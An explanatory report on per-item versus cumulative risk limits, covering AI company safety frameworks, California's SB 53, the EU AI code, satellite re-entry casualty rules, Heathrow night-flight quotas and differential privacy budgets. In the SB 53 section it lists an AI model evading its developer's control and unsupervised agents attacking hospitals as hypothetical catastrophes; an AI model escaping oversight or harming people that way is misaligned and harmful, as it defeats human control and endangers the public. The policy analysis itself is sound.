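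The framework's examples of changes that require a new assessment include released weights and significant new features, but not growth in users. When OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, on 29 September, it published additional tests. An equal increase in activity might not prompt new tests if it came from more people using an existing product. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to add up the risks from all its models. When the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from "other deployments", it reviews other companies' deployments.

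### Other companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies, found that almost none stated a numerical risk tolerance. Most also failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. OpenAI's framework was unusually clear about those capabilities, which makes its partial halt in August more notable. A numerical tolerance would not solve the problem of volume unless the company also stated whether it applied to each request, each model or a whole year of use.

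The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For cyber and weapons misuse, it defines these levels partly by how much expected harm a model adds, which is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's descriptions of what a model can do. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company must make a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But the framework does not put a number on "acceptable" either, so the company's leaders decide how much risk may remain, as at OpenAI.

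## Legal thresholds for frontier AI in California and the European Union

California and the European Union (EU) now regulate the companies that train the most advanced AI models. In both places, the main duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California also defines a catastrophe by a number of casualties or a sum of money. None of these figures limits how much risk a company may take. Companies still set that limit themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their frameworks.

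### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The governor approved SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

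1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm must both be large enough and involve one of these behaviours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two conditions as alternatives, which would make the law much broader. Under the law's wording, if a chatbot's bad engineering advice caused a factory explosion that killed 100 people, the explosion would probably not count, because bad advice is not on the list.

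Suppose AI agents working without supervision attack a regional hospital network, and 60 patients die. In a second case, the agents attack 60 separate hospitals over a year, and one patient dies in each attack. The behaviour and the death toll are the same, but only the first case has more than 50 deaths in a single incident. A developer that foresaw only the second case would have no catastrophic risk to assess. The billion-dollar limit also applies to a single incident.

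The law doesn't define "incident". The state's Attorney General, who enforces it, might argue that 60 attacks through the same software flaw on the same night were one incident. Attacks by different users over a year would be much harder to count as one.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law does not forbid companies to release a model that poses such a risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policies. Its definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which risks companies must study and disclose.

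Developers must report some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person is injured, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In the second hospital case, the developer would have to report the deaths if the agents had escaped its control, but probably not if criminals had launched them deliberately. The law's full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI laws, also requires the office to produce yearly reports combining information about these incidents, beginning in 2027. Those reports could show a rising total, but no total triggers further duties.

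### Why the definition covers one incident at a time

The Legislature does not explain the words "single incident" in its findings. It mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies, so it probably wanted to keep the law narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. A company that had to assess every small harm might also pay less attention to the risk of a biological attack.

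Investigators can more easily attribute harm to a model when it occurs in a single large event, because they can recover the logs and decide whether the model materially contributed. When 60 people die in different places over a year, each death may have several other causes. New York's proposed RAISE Act also addressed attribution, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

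One can estimate how many deaths a model caused without knowing which ones. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a model caused each of 600 deaths, the expected number it caused is 60, even though nobody could prove in court that it caused any particular death. A law that required companies to estimate such totals would need a lower standard of proof than a law that punished them for each death.

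Other laws already cover many smaller harms. Victims can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and prosecutors can charge people who use AI for fraud. SB 53 stops cities from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not stop them from passing rules on smaller harms. These other protections are a good reason not to put every harm into one statute. But courts decide one case at a time, usually after the harm has happened, so they do not fill the gap in the second hospital case.

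### Acceptance criteria in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could have large effects across the EU. Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure to follow but no maximum level of risk.

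A developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For the four risks it must always consider, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must justify the criteria and leave a safety margin for errors. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

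CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set these criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. The code provides only part of that protection. A company must have its framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it can update the framework at other times. It could therefore still loosen a criterion as a model approached it. It would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, within five business days.

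### What developers must add up

The code requires developers to judge whether a single model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. It lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, and a material change in how people use a model is a reason to update the assessment. In this respect the code goes further than OpenAI's framework, but it gives no method for calculating the overall risk.

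The code does not require a developer to add up the risks of all its models. A developer may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain them separately, but the code sets no limit on their combined risk. It also sets no limit on the combined risk from all companies.

Two exemptions in the EU's code of practice could let total risk grow. A developer can skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This avoids repeating tests on nearly identical models, but ten such models may have far more users than one. A developer also need not meet the code's requirements for security against theft if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. Stealing the weaker model would probably add little risk, but the exemption covers more models each time a more capable one is released for download. Comparisons with competitors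 in company frameworks create a similar moving baseline.

Reporting is broader in the EU than in California. A developer that follows the code must report within ten days of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in someone's death. It would therefore have to report all 60 deaths in the second hospital case if they happened in the EU. The AI Office could add them up, but the code sets no total at which the office must act.

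### Who judges the criteria

Following the code does not guarantee that a company has complied with the law, so regulators can still decide that the company's criteria are too weak. A recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Formal technical standards could give companies more certainty, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*.

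The European Commission gained the power to enforce its decisions on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the Commission rejects a company's acceptance criteria, its reasons could be the first official indication of how much risk is too much.

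### Computation as a stand-in for risk

Both laws use training computation to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$, ten times as many. Its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by dividing training into stages.

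Computation serves as a proxy for risk because more computation usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent technical means of checking the figures that companies report.

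### How efficiency gains weaken the thresholds

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold every year, which is an assumption rather than a measured rate. If a capability now takes $10^{26}$ operations, the amount needed after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{3^t}.$$

| Years from now | Operations needed | Above California's threshold | Above the EU's threshold |
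|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over $10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | No | Yes |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | No | Only just |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |

A new model with this capability would fall outside California's definition almost at once and outside the EU's after about 2.1 years, or about 1.4 years with a fivefold yearly gain. The model would be no less dangerous, and more companies could afford to train one because it would cost less.

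A capability threshold, by contrast, would still cover the model however cheap its training became.

Distillation can have the same effect much faster. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computation. If training the teacher took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and training the student took $5 \times 10^{24}$, the student would fall below both thresholds unless regulators also counted the teacher's training. SB 53 counts the computation used to modify an earlier model but does not mention distillation, so it is unclear whether the teacher's computation would count toward the total for a student trained from scratch.

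Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that would otherwise need $10^{26}$ training operations might then need only $10^{24}$. Neither California's threshold nor the EU's counts computation during use. The EU's code makes a large increase in such computation a reason to update a risk assessment, but only for models already classed as a systemic risk.

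EU law partly addresses capability gains below its compute threshold by letting the Commission classify a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above the threshold. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training computation alone, although the Legislature warned in its findings that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

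### More models above the threshold

Training budgets are growing too, which brings more models under the rules. When the EU published its code in July 2025, its threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

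Exact counts are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions had reported Epoch's count as 12 "notable" models. The number is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the two counts probably used different criteria.

The number of models above the threshold can rise even if the threshold is not keeping up with risk. If the largest developers use four times as much computation every year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the newest models from those developers move further above the threshold and the rules cover more models. But smaller developers can also match the leading models of two or three years earlier with training runs that stay below the threshold.

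The growing number of models also strains the regulator. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the 30 models it has to oversee.

### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without requiring new legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for updating the threshold automatically. The paper cites a recommendation to raise it to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically.

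France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's lead authors, supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the presumption of systemic risk. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have helped it identify dangerous models below the threshold. By April it had not committed to a new figure, and it does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

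By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The Legislature would have to change the law to adopt any update. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies to cover as an open choice for the state. That choice could matter beyond California, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

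The case for raising the thresholds is that regulators should concentrate on the most capable models, so a model should leave the strictest category once others have overtaken it. Both laws support this argument. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's review is supposed to keep its definition focused on "the frontier".

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when a better model appears. If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. If efficiency triples each year, $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ in 2023. Raising the EU's threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ would therefore exempt models with up to 270 times the effective computation that the original threshold allowed in 2023.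 Some of those models may be safe, but regulators would need to test their capabilities to find out.

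## Casualty limits for falling satellites

Engineers can calculate the risk from a falling satellite, while nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model. Under a US government guideline in place since 2001, the chance that debris from an object re-entering the atmosphere injures or kills anyone on the ground should be less than 1 in 10,000.

The casualty limit applies to each decision separately, so it does not cap the combined risk from many falling satellites. Cheap launches now let companies operate constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites and replace each one after a few years, which greatly increases the number that fall.

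### How engineers calculate the risk

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, describes the calculation in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress.

Engineers first predict which parts will survive the heat and hit the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a hailstone 4 cm wide. For each part, they work out the area in which it would hit someone. They treat a person as a circle with a radius of 0.34 metres, so even a tiny fragment has an area of 0.36 square metres, and a larger one has more. The sum for all the parts is the casualty area, $A$. The expected number of casualties is

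$$E = A \times D,$$

where $D$ is the average number of people per square metre beneath the orbit, including empty ocean. A satellite whose orbit reaches 53 degrees north and south can fall only between those latitudes, where the forecast for 2035 is about 19 people per square kilometre. If its casualty area is 3 square metres, the expected number of casualties is about 0.00006, or 1 in 17,000, and the satellite passes.

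For most orbits, a casualty area of about 7 square metres corresponds to the casualty risk limit of 1 in 10,000. NASA notes that the 2019 version of the guideline accepts 7 square metres as an alternative test for objects that take many years to come down. But the same area carries more risk as the population grows, and by 2060 debris with that casualty area would exceed the limit from any orbit.

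### Adding up many small risks

If $N$ objects fall independently and each has a probability $p$ of causing a casualty, the expected number of casualties is about $Np$. The probability of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}.$$

| Objects exactly at the limit | Expected casualties | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
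| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The limit allows about one casualty a century at 100 re-entries a year, but about one a year at 10,000, even though every object still complies.

The formula assumes that the objects' risks are independent. That is reasonable for where they land, but any error in estimating what burns up applies to every satellite of the same design.

### The forecast for 2035

Congress asked for the report because the number of satellites was growing rapidly, and the FAA commissioned the technical study from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded non-profit. Its analysts assumed that 12 constellations proposed by March 2021 would all be complete in 2035, with 54,902 satellites in total. If operators replaced each satellite at the end of its design life, about 9,800 would fall every year. The analysts also assumed that each would come down at a random place along its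 orbit and that everyone below would be outdoors.

The debris estimate was based on NASA's prediction that a 560 kg Iridium communications satellite would have a casualty area of about 6 square metres, scaled by weight for other satellites. On that basis, 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground each year, with 0.61 expected casualties. More than 85% of the risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation.

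The FAA also describes an expected 0.61 casualties as a 61% chance of a death, which overstates the risk. That figure means about a 46% chance of at least one casualty, which could be an injury rather than a death. An earlier estimate by Ailor (2020) was at most one casualty every ten years, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

The report lets readers compare the risk per object with the total risk. The last column excludes Starlink's contribution, as if its satellites burned up completely.

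| | 2021, all large objects | 2035, constellation satellites | 2035, if Starlinks leave no debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-entries in the year | 125 | About 9,800 | About 9,800 |
| Average risk per object | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Expected casualties | 0.072 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

In 2021 the average falling object's casualty risk was well over the limit, partly because 40% of falling objects were rocket bodies. In the main forecast, the average risk is about one-ninth as high and well within the limit, but there are 79 times as many objects, so the total risk rises more than eightfold. If Starlink satellites leave no debris, the fall in average risk almost exactly offsets the growth in the number of objects.

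The FAA concludes that the increase over current risk would be "minimal" in that case. This is a little generous, because the 0.08 figure covers only constellation satellites. If other objects kept falling as they did in 2021, the total would roughly double.

### SpaceX's objection

SpaceX replied in October 2023 that the report's claims about Starlink were "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News. It complained that the Aerospace Corporation had neither contacted it nor used SpaceX's analysis. According to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, the main technical objection was that the forecast relied on a 23-year-old study of Iridium satellites that were not designed to burn up.

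This objection is strong because most of the forecast depends on treating Starlinks like Iridiums. A titanium fuel tank from an Iridium satellite reached the ground in California in 2018, but that is poor evidence about a satellite built from different materials.

SpaceX also cited its operating experience. SpaceNews reported that 358 Starlinks had come down by then, with no reports of debris on the ground. The lack of injuries shows very little, because even on the FAA's assumptions those satellites would have caused only about 0.02 casualties. The lack of debris is more informative, because at three dangerous fragments per satellite, roughly 300 should have hit land, and somebody might have found one. But most debris goes unnoticed. Between 1960 and 2021, people recovered pieces from fewer than 90 re-entries of any kind.

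### Satellites designed to burn up

Engineers call the approach "design for demise". They replace parts that survive re-entry, such as those made of titanium or steel, with ones that melt more easily. Hackaday's *Why satellites of the future will be built to burn* (2019) explains why this can be difficult. A satellite turns itself with heavy spinning wheels, often made of steel. An aluminium wheel of the same diameter would be too light, so engineers would have to redesign the whole system.

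Making each satellite safer can lower total risk even under a per-object limit. If ten times as many satellites fall and each is a hundred times safer, total risk drops by 90%. A 286 kg Starlink satellite would pass even if it left as much debris per kilogram as an Iridium satellite, so making it safer reduces total risk without allowing SpaceX to launch more of them.

On the Iridium assumption, however, a satellite heavier than about 490 kg in a typical Starlink orbit would exceed the casualty limit in 2035. It could meet the limit if more of it burned up during re-entry, as in the worked example at the start.

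Steering is the other way to reduce the risk. In 2025, Starlink described how it angles a satellite's solar panels to control drag and bring the satellite down over open ocean. It also aims to keep the impact energy of any surviving part below 3 joules, and has made some parts smaller to meet that target, which reduced efficiency somewhat. With both measures, it estimates the risk from its latest model at less than 1 in 100 million.

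### The fragment in Saskatchewan

In August 2024 somebody found a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. SpaceX traced it to the lid of a modem enclosure on a Starlink satellite. An object of that weight carries 15 joules at only 12 km/h, so it was clearly dangerous. NASA's software and the European Space Agency's had predicted that the lid would burn up completely.

A failed launch in July had left the satellite too low to stay in orbit. SpaceX normally makes its satellites tumble so that they break up early, but it never made contact with several from that launch, and they stayed stable and broke up lower than predicted. SpaceX also concluded that the standard software misjudges the heating of small parts while they are attached to a larger structure. It has since corrected its own calculations and tested components in plasma chambers.

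Two precautions failed together. SpaceX must control a satellite to make it tumble or to aim it at the ocean, so losing contact can disable both precautions.

The company's claims have also become more qualified. In 2021 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, that its first-generation Starlinks posed "zero" risk of human casualty. In 2025 it predicted that about 5% of the mass of a newer model could survive, nearly all of it as tiny, harmless pieces of solar cell.

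### Whether safety has outrun numbers

For Starlink, it probably has. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC that 260 satellites had re-entered between December 2025 and May 2026, with "no calculable risk to life on the ground". Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting* is similarly reassuring. SpaceX recorded only one disposal failure during those months, then three more in June. The Saskatchewan lid is still the only confirmed Starlink fragment in these accounts.

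The figure of 1 in 100 million is much less certain, because it comes from SpaceX's own analysis. If it is right, 10,000 re-entries would cause 0.0001 expected casualties. But if there is a 1% chance that the design has an undetected flaw that raises the risk to 1 in 10,000 per satellite, the expected number rises to about 0.01, a hundred times higher. More re-entries over the ocean will not reveal whether such a flaw exists, since nobody will find whatever survives.

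The evidence doesn't show that falling objects as a whole are becoming safer faster than their number is growing. Rocket upper stages have to withstand high pressure and heat, so designing them to burn up is currently impractical. If every stage used to maintain the 12 constellations fell at random, they would cause 0.17 expected casualties a year, about twice as many as all the satellites other than Starlinks. Steering 90% of the stages into the ocean would cut that to 0.017.

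Large pieces of debris still come down on land. *Debris From Chinese Rocket Found In Minnesota Cornfield* (King, 2026) describes one more than 11 feet wide. After people in Australia found metal spheres, an expert said that "we get surprises now and again" (David, 2026, *Metal spheres found in Australia show how little we still know about falling debris*).

Burning up more of each satellite also adds to atmospheric pollution, which the casualty limit does not cover. An interviewee told the Star-Telegram that about 500 Starlinks had burned up in one six-month period, adding at least twice as much aluminium to the atmosphere as meteorites do. An astronomer writing in Scientific American warned that pollution from launches and re-entries could have "potentially disastrous global effects".

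### Proposals for a limit on a whole constellation

Since 2019, the US guideline has advised anyone planning a constellation of 100 or more satellites to "limit the cumulative reentry human casualty risk". But it sets no maximum and does not specify whether to add up the risk over a year or over the constellation's whole life. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that designers also assess the risk of the whole system each year, but it sets no maximum either.

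When the FCC asked whether it should regulate cumulative risk, companies that operated or might operate large constellations preferred to keep assessing each satellite separately, while most other commenters preferred a cumulative assessment. A cumulative limit would be stricter for large constellations. If a constellation had to keep its yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 and 6,000 of its satellites fell each year, each satellite would need a risk below 1 in 60 million. A rival with 60 re-entries a year could meet the same limit with satellites a hundred times as dangerous.

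SpaceX's own estimate would meet even that standard. If the estimate is correct, such a limit would barely constrain the company until more than 10,000 of its satellites fell each year.

The FAA raised practical problems with an annual limit. Regulators would have to decide whether the first applicants could use up the whole allowance or everyone would get an equal share. They would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launched or the year it was due to fall, which is hard to predict.

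Another objection is that the risk to any one person is very small. Even in the main forecast for 2035, it is about 1 in 13 billion a year, and the FAA considers individual risk the better measure for such rare events. This is a good reason for people not to worry about satellites, but a weaker reason not to count casualties, because the risk applies to eight billion people.

### What regulators had decided by 2026

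The FCC's casualty rule still applied to "an individual spacecraft" in 2026, and neither the FCC nor the FAA appears to have adopted a numerical limit for whole constellations. The FAA said in 2023 that it could write a rule on cumulative risk but would not if the FCC acted first. The FAA's authority would not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad.

The FCC has also limited the number of satellites by approving them in stages. In January, the FCC (2026) authorised 7,500 more second-generation Starlinks, for a total of 15,000. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the agency deferred the rest of SpaceX's request because of technical, orbital and safety concerns, and wanted data on how the satellites performed. Staged approval limits how many satellites can fall before regulators learn whether the safety estimates are right.

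In February the FCC (2026) invited comments on a much larger application, SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbit. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to consider the safety of the whole system, pointing out that a 99% success rate for disposal could still mean 10,000 failures. If all of those satellites eventually fell, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a casualty, the expected toll would be one casualty.

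SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) defends its plan for one million satellites by citing surging demand for AI computing. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* commits only to the existing standard, which requires either that no surviving part exceed 15 joules or that the casualty risk be below 1 in 10,000 per satellite. That risk limit is 10,000 times SpaceX's estimate for current Starlink satellites. If all one million satellites re-entered at the limit, 100 casualties would be expected, compared with 0.01 at the estimated rate.

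SpaceX plans instead to send many of the satellites into high Earth orbits or into orbit around the Sun, partly to minimise the effects on the atmosphere of burning up so many.

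## Limits on total harm: night flights and privacy budgets

Limits on total harm, like those proposed for satellite constellations, already exist in other fields. The British government limits the total noise from Heathrow's night flights each season. Organisations that publish statistics about people sometimes limit how much all their figures together can reveal about any one person. Under either rule, a flight or statistic that does very little harm can still be ruled out if it would push the total over the limit.

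### Heathrow's noise quota

Every aircraft that lands or takes off at Heathrow between 23:30 and 06:00 uses up points according to its type's certified noise level. The Department for Transport's *Night flight restrictions* (2024) assigns 1 point to a type certified at 90 to 92.9 decibels and halves the points for each step of 3 decibels down, so a type at 87 to 89.9 uses half a point. Types below 81 decibels use none. A drop of 3 decibels also halves the sound energy, so twenty flights at half a point produce about as much sound energy as ten flights at 1 point.

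Until October 2028, Heathrow can use up to 2,735 points each summer season and 2,415 each winter. It is also limited to 3,250 night flights in summer and 2,550 in winter. Night flights must stop when either allowance runs out, apart from exempt flights and a small permitted overrun.

Airlines have been replacing older long-haul aircraft with quieter ones such as the Airbus A350. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft movements, fleet mix and noise quota usage* (2024) shows that Heathrow's average night flight used 0.80 noise quota points in 2019 and 0.59 in 2023. More late-running flights by smaller aircraft may also have lowered the average. The table applies today's summer limits to several averages, including summer 2015's from the Department for Transport's *Designated airport night flight statistics*.

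| Average points per flight | Flights that 2,735 points would cover | Limit that Heathrow would reach first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 (summer 2015) | 2,681 | Noise |
| 0.80 (2019) | 3,419 | Flights |
| 0.59 (2023) | 4,636 | Flights |
| 0.25 | 10,940 | Flights |
| 0 | Unlimited | Flights |

At the 2023 average, the noise quota alone would allow about 21 flights a night in summer. The flight limit allows about 15.

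The flight limit now constrains Heathrow more than the noise quota does. In summer 2023, when traffic was still recovering from the pandemic, 2,528 flights used only 55% of the noise quota, according to the Department for Transport's *The current situation at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted Airports*. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Night Flying* (2025) gives totals of 2,544 flights for the following winter, six short of the flight limit, and 3,142 for summer 2024, 97% of the limit. If the average flight still used 0.6 points, Heathrow left about 30% of its noise quota unused that summer.

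Between 2019 and 2023, night flights at Gatwick rose from about 13,800 a year to 15,300, while the noise points they used fell from about 5,300 to 4,700.

### Why the number of flights has its own limit

In July 1993, ministers announced that they would control night flights by noise points alone. Local councils sued and won. The judge held that the law required a maximum number of flights, which had "no part to play" in the new scheme (Tan, 1993, *Proposed night flying restrictions unlawful*). The government then added a maximum. Heathrow's flight limits in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1994) are the same as today's.

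Ministers later tried to change the law itself. The House of Lords voted 167 to 127 to keep the flight limit, as UK Parliament's *Civil Aviation Bill* (2006) records. The government dropped the attempt that July, according to *Government Admits Defeat on Key Night Flights Issue* by HACAN, a group that campaigns against noise from Heathrow.

Residents care about the number of flights as well as their loudness. The Department for Transport's *Night Flight Restrictions at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted from October 2025* (2024) reports that some residents say a single flight at 04:30 can ruin a night's sleep. Two half-point flights count the same as one 1-point flight, but they can wake someone twice. Most people also hear a 3-decibel drop as a slight change, not as half the noise.

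The quietest aircraft were the clearest example of the problem, because they once counted towards neither limit. The Department for Transport's *Night flight restrictions at the designated airports 2017 2022* warned of a "theoretically unlimited" number of such flights. In 2017 the government decided to count them towards the flight limit.

Airlines reply that the purpose is to reduce noise, not flights, and that the flight limit gives them no room to grow in return for buying quieter aircraft. They would be right if total sound energy were a good measure of lost sleep. When the department set the current limits, it was still waiting for evidence on that from a study of aircraft noise and sleep, which it had commissioned and planned to publish in autumn 2026.

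The noise quota therefore limits total harm, but only the kind it measures, which can leave out much of the harm people care about. Similarly, a limit on false alerts would not limit the number of faces that police scan.

### How privacy losses add up

If a hospital publishes how many of its patients have HIV, someone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last patient's status by subtraction. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a way to limit such leaks. The hospital adds random noise to each statistic it publishes, and a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$) measures how much the statistic can still reveal about any one patient.

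Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the noisy method of answering. For every possible set of answers $S$, the method must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Epsilon limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any answer. When epsilon is 0.1, the record can change that chance by a factor of at most 1.105. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has HIV, one answer at this epsilon can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%.

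More answers reveal more. If the noise in each is independent, the factors multiply, so the epsilons add:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n.$$

Under this rule, called basic composition, 100 queries at 0.1 each can add up to 10, and the snoop's confidence could rise from 50% to 99.995%. For example, the snoop can reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. With the usual kind of noise, each count is typically off by about 10 patients, but the average of 100 answers is typically off by only about one.

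To enforce a limit, the hospital sets a total, called a privacy budget, and subtracts the epsilon of each query. If the budget is 10 and each query uses 0.1, the hospital must refuse the 101st, even if it would be more useful than all the others. Heathrow's quota renews every season, but a privacy budget for the same data should not, because the hospital cannot take back answers it has already released.

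Adding the epsilons gives a worst case. A more refined calculation, advanced composition, puts the total for the same 100 queries at about 6.3, if the hospital accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. A budget of 10 then covers about 216 queries instead of 100. This calculation improves only the estimate of the total. Each query still causes the same privacy loss, whereas a quieter aircraft makes less noise. If the hospital answers the extra queries, the people in the data lose more privacy than under the cruder calculation, although the budget is still 10.

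### Choosing the total for the 2020 census

People have to decide how large a privacy budget should be, even though mathematical methods can enforce it. The US Census Bureau had to choose one for the 2020 census figures that states use to draw electoral districts. In April 2021 it published trial data with a total epsilon of 12.2. Many users wanted more accurate figures for small areas, and in June a committee of Bureau officials raised the total to 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

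Because epsilon is an exponent, the factor by which the figures could in theory shift an attacker's odds rose much more than epsilon did, from about 200,000 to more than 300 million. A real attacker would probably learn far less, since the Bureau spread the budget over many statistics. But with a factor that large, the formal guarantee is very weak, and most of the protection depends on how hard an attack would be in practice.

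The budget did not cover each state's population, which the Bureau published exactly because it determines how many seats the state gets in the House of Representatives. Later census tables had their own budgets, so the total for the whole census was higher than 19.61.

### Dividing and measuring the total

When a limit on total harm is too small to meet demand, somebody has to decide who may use it. ACL, the company that allocates Heathrow's slots, divides the night quota under its *LHR Local Rule 1* (2026) through historic rights, which favour airlines already there, and a reserve of at least 5% of the available flights. Operators of business jets and freight aircraft have told the Department for Transport that they can find few or no night slots at short notice. American officials expected similar disputes over a limit for whole satellite constellations.

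A regulator can answer this objection by keeping the total and changing the shares, for instance with an auction or a larger reserve. That works if one authority controls access, as at an airport. Privacy budgets often lack such an authority. If a hospital, a tax office and a census bureau each spend an epsilon of 1 on data about the same person, that person's total is 3, but each organisation sees only its own share. A limit on the total risk from AI companies in several countries would have the same problem.

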